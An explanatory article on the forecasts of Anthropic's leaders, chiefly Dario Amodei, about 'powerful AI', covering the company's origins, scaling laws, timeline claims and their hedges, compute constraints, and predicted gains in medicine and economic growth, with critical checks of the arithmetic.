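# Anthropic's leaders on powerful AI: their forecasts, their warnings and the response

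## The company, the people and the ideas behind the forecasts

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them for writing, research and programming. Since 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his colleagues have said publicly that AI more able than the best human experts may arrive within a few years. They expect it to bring large gains in medicine and economic growth. They also warn of lost office jobs, AI systems that build their own successors, and catastrophe. Some critics call these claims hype, or fear-mongering that benefits the company, while others find the warnings too mild.

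### The break with OpenAI

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in early 2021. They had left OpenAI in December 2020, four weeks before the launch, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the interests of shareholders. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

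Accounts differ on why the founders left OpenAI. They usually say they wanted a company that put safety first from the start, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* summarises a fuller explanation that Amodei gave on a podcast. Work on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had persuaded him that such models would improve enormously if developers made them bigger and gave them more data and computing power. He pressed this view on OpenAI's leaders and thinks they were coming round to it, but he doubted that the company, under its chief executive Sam Altman, was seriously committed to building such systems responsibly. Mint's *Why argue with someone you don't trust?* reports a June 2026 Bloomberg interview in which he attributed the split to a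 difference of vision and a lack of trust.

Other accounts of the group's departure from OpenAI differ. In a notice at the end of 2020, quoted by the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny in *Výzkum, či byznys?*, OpenAI said the new venture would concentrate more on research. Amodei denies a rumor that the group rebelled against OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, according to Exame's *Os dissidentes do ChatGPT*. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, describes quarrels over power and credit as well as the disagreement about safety.

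Most of this is recollection, and the founders have an obvious interest in the nobler version. Some of the evidence is older than the split, though. According to Kevin Roose's reporting for The Atlantic, which 龙 summarises in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei wrote a 26-page internal essay in 2017 called "Big Blob of Compute", in which he argued that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale. That December he wrote to OpenAI's executives to oppose a proposal to auction rights to its future technology among governments, which he thought would feed an arms race. (OpenAI says that it never considered selling such technology to any country.) So Amodei seems to have believed that large models would become very capable, and worried about who would control them, before he had a company of his own to promote. That counts against the idea that he invented these views as marketing.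 It doesn't show that they are true, and he could still profit from them even if he is sincere.

### The speakers

Four of the founders speak most often for Anthropic about the future of AI. Dario Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics and worked at Google before he joined OpenAI in 2016. He ran its safety team and a team that studied scaling laws, and became vice president of research. He is now best known for long essays on what AI may do to the world, and most of the disputed forecasts are his.

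His younger sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has a background in management. She worked at the payments company Stripe, joined OpenAI in 2018 and became its vice president of safety and policy.

Jack Clark was a technology journalist until 2016, when he too joined OpenAI, where he led policy work. At Anthropic he was head of policy and then, from March 2026, head of public benefit. He founded the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank on the effects of AI.

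Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, is a theoretical physicist and a professor at Johns Hopkins University. He was one of the two leaders of the 2020 research on scaling laws. According to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares*, he also helped develop what Anthropic calls constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles.

### Scaling laws

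Amodei's explanation of why he expects so much so soon starts from a regularity that he and several of his co-founders helped measure at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models, varying mainly the size of the model, the amount of training text, and the compute, which is the total arithmetic spent on training. Size is counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network that training sets, and it ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers also varied the shape of the networks, for instance by making them deeper or wider, and found that shape mattered very little compared with size.

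They measured the loss on text that they had held back from training. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the higher the probability it gives to the token that does come next, the lower the loss. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss is a single number for how well the model predicts language.

The loss fell as any of the three quantities grew, and it fell along a power law, so long as the other two were not holding the model back. For model size the fitted formula is

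$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the loss. In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by the same other factor, wherever one starts. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, so every doubling takes off about 5 percent. On a graph where both axes are logarithmic, the points fall on a straight line.

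For a model with one billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.4, meaning the model assigns the correct next token a probability of roughly 9 percent (a geometric average). At ten billion parameters the loss is about 2.0 and the probability roughly 14 percent, and at a hundred billion they are about 1.7 and 19 percent. The last two pairs are extrapolations, since the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. Such extrapolation makes the formula useful to developers, who can train cheap small models, fit a line to the results and extend it to estimate the loss an expensive large model should reach.

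The returns diminish steeply. By the same formula, halving the loss takes about nine thousand times as many parameters. For compute divided optimally between model size and training, Kaplan and colleagues fitted an even smaller exponent, 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, still puts the gain from each doubling of model or data at only a few percent.

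Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the law holds, and they expected it to fail at some point. Nobody can predict language perfectly, so the loss has to level off above zero. Their curves for compute and data also contradict each other when extended to around a trillion parameters, a figure they thought could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, adds a minimum loss to the formula, which it treats as a local empirical model because the slope varies between experimental settings.

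### What the law leaves open

The 2020 result is about average loss. It doesn't predict which abilities a model of a given size will have, or when models will gain them. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this. They left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks, and they compared the problem to economic growth, where the particular inventions can't be identified from the smooth total.

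Two years later Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), including all four speakers, examined the gap in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argue that a lower loss does go with better performance on average across many tasks, which is why scaling laws take some of the risk out of investing in a larger model. But individual abilities can jump suddenly. In one family of OpenAI models, those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time, while a model of 13 billion got 8 percent right and one of 175 billion got 80 percent. On a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, where guessing scores 25 percent, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed under 30 percent, and the full model of 280 billion reached 60 percent. They compare this to the weather, since a single day is harder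 to predict than a seasonal average, and admit of the jumps that "it is not clear when or why this happens".

Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, so steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump in correct answers. But even if so, nobody could have predicted from the smooth loss curve of 2020 how large a model would have to be to learn to add.

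In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) takes scaling laws to mean that AI systems reliably improve at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure" as developers add computing power and training tasks. This claim is much broader than a curve of loss on web text, and it relies on years of later experience with larger models. Using the curve to forecast what will happen to doctors or office workers also requires judgements about which abilities will come with a given loss and what people will do with them.

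### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Writers disagree about which people and which work should count. Amodei instead uses the term "powerful AI", roughly meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and train better AI systems, which then do the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, thezvi treats "closing the loop" as another name for this process.

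A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50 percent, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households. It can be slow, so a forecast about what AI can do may come true years before a forecast about its effects on jobs or growth.

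### Will, could and unless

Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's leaders is about what kind of claim they made. A forecast commits the speaker to an event and, at its most useful, to a date, so that anyone can check it once the date passes. Kaplan and colleagues made an undated forecast in 2020, writing that they expected larger language models to perform better than those of the time. Amodei made a dated one about hardware in his 2026 essay, writing that the computing clusters projected for about 2027 match what is needed to run millions of copies of a powerful AI.

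A possibility claim is a statement that something could happen as early as a given date. In the same essay, Amodei writes that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", and adds that it could be considerably further out. Two years without powerful AI would not refute that sentence. Knowing the odds would help a listener, since "could" may mean a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, and those call for very different plans. A speaker who says "could be soon" year after year should gradually lose credibility, even if no single statement was false. Amodei is not consistent about the odds here. He writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", but a little later he sees "a strong chance it could be very soon". Read strictly, a strong chance that something could happen is a weaker claim than a strong chance that it will, but few readers will notice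 the difference.

A conditional warning contains an "if" or an "unless", as in "this harm will come unless we act". Amodei gave one on the podcast about leaving OpenAI when he said that if models are going to match the human brain, "we'd better get this right". Such warnings are the hardest to score because, if people act and the harm stays away, an outside observer can't tell whether the warning worked or was needless. If people ignore the warning and nothing happens, the speaker was wrong or early. A fair test therefore has to establish first whether the condition held, and then whether the harm came.

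## What the leaders mean by powerful AI, and why they expect it soon

### Amodei's definition

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defines powerful AI by a list of properties. He repeats the list in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but his dates and figures have changed. He expects powerful AI to be much like today's language models, though it might have a different design or consist of several models working together.

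The best-known property is intelligence. The system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", and his examples of fields are biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. No human is that good at so many things, so this is a much higher standard than AGI usually implies.

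The system can also do whatever a person can do through a computer, and Amodei requires it to do all of this better than the most capable humans. It types, uses a mouse, speaks, watches video and browses the internet, so it can order materials or direct an experiment by giving people instructions. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

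According to the rest of the definition, the developer can use the computers that trained the model to run millions of copies of it. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though physical processes or slow software may limit it. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

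Amodei thinks nobody could miss the arrival of powerful AI. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a podcast interview of February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the idea that AI had basically reached AGI already. Amodei disagreed and said that if the country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it". This makes his forecast easier to check, because he can't easily claim later that powerful AI arrived unnoticed.

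### Why he avoids the term AGI

Amodei writes in the 2024 essay that he dislikes the term AGI. He prefers "powerful AI" because AGI has "sci-fi" connotations, according to Business Insider's *Here's how Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defines artificial general intelligence* (2024). In the essay he also objects that people who discuss radical AI futures like to bring in uploaded minds and space exploration. He thinks this makes everyone else take the subject less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. He doesn't claim that such technologies are impossible. In early 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was a "marketing term", Windows Central reported.

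The term is certainly vague. According to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), Daniela Amodei told CNBC that by some definitions of AGI "we've already surpassed that", with coding as the clearest example. A month later her brother told Patel that he didn't believe AI was basically at AGI. They may well agree about what the models can do and differ only over the definition. Amodei's own term at least comes with a list. (A cynic could add that "a country of geniuses" is a better slogan than AGI ever was.)

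### The arithmetic of the country

To turn copies into people, multiply the number of copies by their speed:

$$W = N \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies running at once, $s$ is how many times faster than a person each one works, and $W$ is the number of people who would get through the same amount of thinking. One million copies at 10 times human speed match 10 million people, and five million copies at that speed match 50 million. Ten million copies at 100 times human speed match a billion people, so the 2024 definition already covered a very wide range. The formula also leaves out hours worked. A copy that runs all week works 168 hours to an office worker's 40, which would multiply the result by about four.

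Amodei has raised the number of AI copies he describes since 2024, when he wrote of "millions". In January 2026 he asked readers to imagine "50 million people", all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and to imagine being a national security adviser who has to assess them. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, raised the number to 100 million and assigned them in blocks of 10 million to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and science.

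The later figures count people while the first counted copies, so they aren't necessarily an escalation. Five million copies at tenfold speed do the work of 50 million people, and ten million copies do the work of 100 million, so both figures fit easily inside the 2024 range. He doesn't derive either number. In January he also gave his 50 million people a tenfold speed advantage, which taken literally makes them equivalent to 500 million. Earlier in the same passage he describes AI systems working "hundreds of times faster than humans", although his definition stops at 100 times. It seems best to treat all these figures as illustrations of scale. The headline of *Country of geniuses in a data center*, a Fortune article (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), turned the thought experiment into a prediction that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel winners.

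Multiplying copies by speed also assumes that the work divides neatly and never has to wait. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Amodei mentioned to Patel in another context, gives the speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

where $p$ is the share of the job that speeds up. Suppose thinking takes 80 percent of a research project and waiting for experiments takes 20 percent. Thinking 10 times faster makes the whole project about 3.6 times faster, and thinking 100 times faster makes it only about 4.8 times faster. A country of 50 million geniuses would therefore achieve far less than 50 million times what one genius does, at least in any field that depends on experiments. Amodei accepts this, and in the 2024 essay he rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days.

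### What they have said about the date

Amodei and Anthropic have made public statements since 2023 about when powerful AI might arrive. In 2026, Patel recalled one from an earlier interview with Amodei and quoted another as the company's prediction. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes annotated notes on AI, records that Amodei repeated his 2026–2027 timeframe in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

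| Date and occasion | Forecast | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, interview with Patel | In three years, systems that in an hour's conversation are "hard to tell" from "a generally well-educated human" (Patel's recollection) | None in Patel's version |
| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | "there are also ways it could take much longer" |
| Early 2025, press interviews | AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything (Windows Central's paraphrase) | "could" |
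| January 2025, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | 2026–2027 (Lockwood's summary) | None in Lockwood's summary |
| Anthropic's prediction, as Patel quoted it in February 2026 | By late 2026 or early 2027, "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" | None in Patel's version |
| January 2026, World Economic Forum in Davos | AI will replace the work of software engineers within a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez's paraphrase) | None reported |
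| January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | "it could also be considerably further out" |
| February 2026, interview with Patel | "more like one to two, maybe more like one to three" years | "this is more like a 50/50 thing" |
| June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "we are likely to get" powerful AI | "If these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer" |

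These forecasts vary in what they predict. The 2023 one was about conversation, a far lower standard than powerful AI. Patel agreed that it had come true but found this unsatisfying, because he had expected a system that talked so well to be able to automate much of white-collar work. The Davos statement was about one profession.

Amodei's forecast for powerful AI has moved later. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be 1–2 years away and presented this as what he had written in 2024. But one to two years from October 2024 ends in October 2026, fifteen months earlier than the same period counted from January 2026, which ends in January 2028. He has always allowed for some delay, and told Patel he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

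Retellings of these forecasts also tend to drop the hedges. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei's "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would be a reality within a year or two. He had written that there was "a decent chance" of it in 1–2 years and "a very strong chance" in the next few. Amodei also dropped his own hedge in the February interview. Recalling his 2024 essay, he told Patel: "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027." He had written only that it could come as early as 2026.

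### The argument for a short timeline

Amodei gives his reasons briefly in *The Adolescence of Technology* and defended them at length with Patel. Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. For over a decade, AI systems have improved steadily as developers added computing power, and this is continuing.
2. The same methods, perhaps with modest additions, will supply the abilities that the systems still lack.
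3. AI systems already speed up the work of building better AI systems.
4. Therefore AI will overtake human experts at nearly everything within a few years.

He says AI has progressed from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and is now beginning to do PhD-level and professional work. By "the end of the exponential" he means the approaching point at which AI passes the best humans. In the essay he writes that if the trend continues, which he grants isn't certain, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" before it does. His forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether the trend continues and leads where he thinks.

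### Does adding computing power keep working?

Amodei told Patel that he still holds the view in his 2017 memo on the "big blob of compute". He thinks clever new methods matter very little compared with seven things: the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

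The scaling laws of 2020 covered pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Patel objected that nobody has published a comparable law for this stage. Amodei replied that reinforcement learning scales the same way. He said other companies have reported that scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. He also said Anthropic sees this pattern across a wide variety of tasks, though outsiders have only his word for that.

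Patel then raised a deeper objection, paraphrasing Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A person can learn to use a spreadsheet without billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments. If models need all that, perhaps they lack the core of human learning, and developers are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei conceded that there is "a genuine puzzle here", since models train on trillions of words, more than any human sees. But he doubts that it matters. Evolution has already built a lot into the human brain, while a model starts from random numbers, so he sees a model's training as something between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime.

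He also said that the practice environments aren't meant to teach every skill one at a time. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, trained on a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had specifically taught it, such as a crude form of statistical regression when continuing a list of house sizes and prices. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as it spreads from mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. The GPT models are a real precedent, but only one, and they concern text prediction.

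Amodei also writes in the June essay that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". The 2020 law predicts a much weaker relationship, with steeply diminishing returns. Computing power itself has grown exponentially, and developers have bought steady gains with rapidly growing spending. Amodei seems to know this, because elsewhere in the interview he speaks of logarithmic returns. His better evidence for exponential growth in ability is the time horizon. In a footnote to the January essay he cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. The "decade-long track record" must likewise refer to progress in AI broadly, since the fitted law for language models dates only from 2020.

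### Are there enough chips and power?

If steady progress needs computing power to keep multiplying, the industry has to keep building more. Amodei gave Patel rough figures for industry-wide construction, measured by the electricity the computers draw. He put it at 10–15 gigawatts in 2026, growing about threefold a year to 30–40 in 2027, perhaps 100 in 2028 and perhaps 300 in 2029. He reckoned that each gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year, so 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year.

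He got these numbers by extending a trend in his head, which doesn't settle whether chip factories and power companies can keep up with it. He also conceded that the tripling has to end. He thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10–20 percent a year, which would be extraordinary but still far too slow to sustain an industry that triples annually. (How much Anthropic itself dares to buy is a separate matter, since he said that a forecast wrong by one year could bankrupt it.)

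So the argument depends on powerful AI arriving before the money runs short. That's plausible if it is one to three years away. The same reasoning is much harder to extend over ten years, since tripling every year for that long would multiply the industry's computing power by about 59,000. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, more of the progress will probably have to come from better methods, which Amodei generally thinks matter little.

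In a passage of the January essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". Lockwood strongly disagrees, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that developers can find clever methods that don't depend on building fast. If he's right, a chip shortage would delay powerful AI less than Amodei supposes, but cleverness would also matter more than the big-blob view allows.

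### Will the missing abilities arrive?

Patel's main objection was that language models don't learn on the job, an ability researchers call continual learning. His video editors spend months absorbing his tastes and his audience's preferences, but a model doesn't improve in this way by working for him. Developers fix its parameters when training ends, and afterwards the only new information it can use is what is in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Patel said that models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking good clips from a transcript, and that he can't coach them to do better as he could an employee.

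Amodei replied that pre-training already gives models far broader knowledge than any person has. Models also learn from what's in their context window, and a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He called this learning a bit weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job. Still, he thinks broad knowledge and learning from context may be enough for the country of geniuses, and he sees "a good chance" that developers will also solve continual learning within a year or two. For the editing job, he imagines a system that studies Patel's earlier interviews and edits, reads what viewers say online, and asks the staff questions.

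He also pointed to coding, where programmers rarely complain that a model hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it reads the whole codebase into its context. Patel answered that code is a special case, because programmers write down most of what a newcomer needs to know. Patel's point seems to me the stronger one, though it is limited.

If the knowledge exists only in people's heads, a longer context window won't provide it, and the model would have to ask them for it.

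The two also disagreed about how quickly context windows can grow. Patel said they had lengthened from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly that range for about two years. He added that people report worse answers when models work with very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem rather than a research one. He said quality drops when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones, and that storing long contexts in the chips' memory is difficult.

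Finally, Patel asked why anyone should expect continual learning to be the last missing piece, when nobody had been discussing it a couple of years earlier. Amodei answered that critics used to say models could master grammar but never meaning, or that they couldn't reason, and that these barriers disappeared as models grew. He granted that some barriers are real, including the need for data. This record is a good reason to doubt any particular claim that models will never do something. It is weaker evidence that no barrier will last, because it is little help in predicting how long the next one will take to overcome.

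Training works best when a computer can check the result, as it can by running tests on code. Amodei said that his one "fundamental uncertainty", even on long timescales, concerns tasks that a computer can't check this way, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He is almost sure that skill will carry over from checkable tasks, and says Anthropic already sees this happening. But his definition of powerful AI includes writing great novels and doing new science, so if the skill carries over only partly, an AI could be superb at programming and still not meet the definition.

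Amodei also said that models must still become reliable at operating a computer. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from around 15 percent to 65–70 percent in 15 months. He expects robotics to take another year or two after the country of geniuses arrives.

### How much does AI already help?

In February 2026, Amodei estimated that the overall speed-up from coding models was perhaps 15–20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. He expects the gain to snowball, and had written in January that AI might be only 1–2 years from building its successors on its own. Patel countered with a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20 percent less done. Amodei replied that inside Anthropic the benefit is "really unambiguous".

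### The odds he gives

In the Patel interview, Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent. He split the remaining 10 percent about evenly between disruptions, such as turmoil at several AI companies or a war over Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and doubt about whether AI can master tasks that nobody can easily check. Later he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%". His hunch was about 50/50 that it would come within one to three years, but he also spoke of "very high conviction" that it would come within a few years.

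These are personal judgements, not calculations from a model. The 50/50 figure is still his most informative statement about timing, because it gives a probability for the near-term claim. It leaves about an even chance that powerful AI will not exist by early 2029. That is a much less certain forecast than the late 2026 or early 2027 date that Patel quoted as Anthropic's prediction.

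## The benefits they expect in medicine and the economy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei assumes that powerful AI will arrive and describes what could happen in the following five to ten years if everything goes well. Nobody can check his predictions until powerful AI exists. He calls them educated guesses and expects many details to be wrong. He also wanted to correct the impression that he is a "doomer", and explains that he talks so much about risks because he sees them as the only obstacle to a very good future.

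### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence in the same way, asking how much faster a task gets done if whoever does it is smarter, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

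He lists five limits. The first is the speed of the physical world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little more than speed up the building of a bigger accelerator. The third is that some systems are inherently complex. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, tiny errors grow exponentially, so even a huge increase in computing power lets anyone predict only slightly further ahead. The fourth is that laws, habits and governments slow progress, and he blames regulation or misplaced fear for holding back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth is physical law, which nobody can get around.

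Amodei expects faster progress than this list alone would suggest, because he believes most of these limits loosen over time. Intelligent systems could design laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, build the instruments that collect the missing data, or help governments run clinical trials better. He expects the obstacles to slow AI heavily at first, and AI then to find more and more ways around them. His forecast depends on how fast this happens, which his framework doesn't establish. He estimates the returns to intelligence by judgement, field by field, and is most confident about biology, in which he trained.

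### Ten times as many breakthroughs

Many biologists doubt that AI can transform their field, because software can analyse data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that they are imagining the wrong thing. Powerful AI would be a virtual biologist that designs and directs the experiments itself and invents new methods. The rest of his argument has four steps:

1. A very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR.
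2. Ingenuity limits the rate of these discoveries more than money or laboratory time does.
3. Millions of brilliant AI researchers could therefore make them at least ten times faster.
4. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them, so 50 to 100 years of progress could happen in 5 to 10.

He gives several reasons for the second step, on which the rest of the argument depends. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries came long after they were possible. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often small and poorly supported. Many discoveries also don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

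These are decent reasons, but each has another explanation. Scientists who make one great discovery attract money and talented students, which helps them make the next. Nobody can count the equally odd bacterial sequences that turned out to be useless, so it is easy to say in hindsight that CRISPR could have been discovered sooner. If most oddities lead nowhere, testing them may be the slow part.

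The estimate also depends on the fourth step. If the big discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times faster, while the other half continues at its old speed, total progress is 5.5 times faster. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, and five years only about 27. Reaching Amodei's figure of 100 years would require nearly everything else to speed up as well.

He doesn't forecast faster progress because experiments take time, and some have to be repeated a minimum number of times however clever the researcher is. He is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, because such delays limit how soon results arrive but not how many arrive together. Some readers have objected that he should expect much faster change, since AI wouldn't stop at the level of the best humans. In a footnote he accepts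 that powerful AI will probably build more powerful AI, but thinks the other limits would reduce the effect.

### The predictions for medicine

Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century", meaning that biology and medicine would make a century's progress in a few years. He expects medicine to reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease. Embryo screening would prevent most genetic disease, and a safer successor to CRISPR would cure most of the rest. He also expects Alzheimer's to become preventable, although damage already done may be hard to reverse. He thinks diabetes, heart disease and autoimmune diseases are mostly easier problems than cancer. People would also gain what he calls biological freedom, meaning control over their weight, appearance and reproduction.

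Some of Dario Amodei's forecasts go beyond the trends he cites for them. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 percent a year, which he takes to mean that medicine is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. A hundred years at that rate would cut the death rate by about 87 percent. He thinks reductions of 95 percent or more are possible, but a 95 percent reduction would take almost 150 years at the same rate.

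Amodei's most radical prediction is that the human lifespan will double to about 150. He notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so a second doubling would be "on trend". As he acknowledges, the first came largely from preventing children's deaths, and the second would require drugs that slow ageing. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50 percent. Nobody can watch a person reach 150 within a ten-year study, so he would rely on biomarkers, which are measurable signs of ageing such as chemicals in the blood. This works only if improving the marker means slower ageing. He admits that scientists might find a treatment that doubles lifespan before they can confirm that it does.

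### Minds, poor countries, governments and work

Amodei applies the same reasoning to the brain and guesses that most mental illness is probably curable. He expects help from new drugs, genetics, tools that read and control individual neurons, behavioural treatment, and AI research itself. For example, researchers studying the inner workings of artificial neural networks found a computational mechanism that biologists later found in the brains of mice. Conditions that come from the brain's structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder to treat.

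He is less sure that poor countries would share these benefits, because distribution depends on governments, trust and honest officials. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Health campaigns have eradicated smallpox, and a vaccine given only once is much easier to deliver than repeated treatment.

He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace, and notes that it would make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore wants democracies to gain a lead by controlling the supply of chips, and then to offer the benefits of AI to countries that join them.

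Dario Amodei expects people to remain useful at work for a while even after powerful AI arrives. If AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and get far more done, and physical work will stay human for longer. He thinks AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that this stops being true. He has no settled answer for what to do then, though he thinks a universal basic income might be a small part of it. He worries less about people losing a sense of meaning, since most aren't the best in the world at anything and enjoy their lives anyway.

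### How fast could the economy grow?

The 2024 essay contains a growth figure only for poor countries. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which they grow by 20 percent a year, with half of this coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that sustained growth of 10–20 percent a year may be possible more generally, the same range he later gave Patel. For comparison, 2 to 3 percent is normal for a rich country. The number of years an economy takes to double is

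$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

where $g$ is the annual growth rate, written as a decimal.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times |

The precedent for 10 percent growth is several East Asian economies in the late 20th century. They could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. A country that already has the best technology can't do that, so the precedent supports his hopes for Africa better than it supports 10 percent growth in the United States.

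Amodei writes that 20 percent annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level of roughly $13,000 in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, the region would reach only about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, slightly short of China's level, before allowing for population growth. He adds that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the present American level of about $75,000. Only countries that already have at least about $12,000 per person could do so in ten years, which leaves out India and most other poor countries.

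Some economists expect far smaller gains. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over a decade. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably take over in that time, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14 percent. This doesn't quite contradict Amodei, because Acemoglu was estimating the effect of AI roughly like that of 2023. Amodei's forecast applies only if powerful AI arrives, in which case the 4.6 percent would be far too low. The two therefore disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

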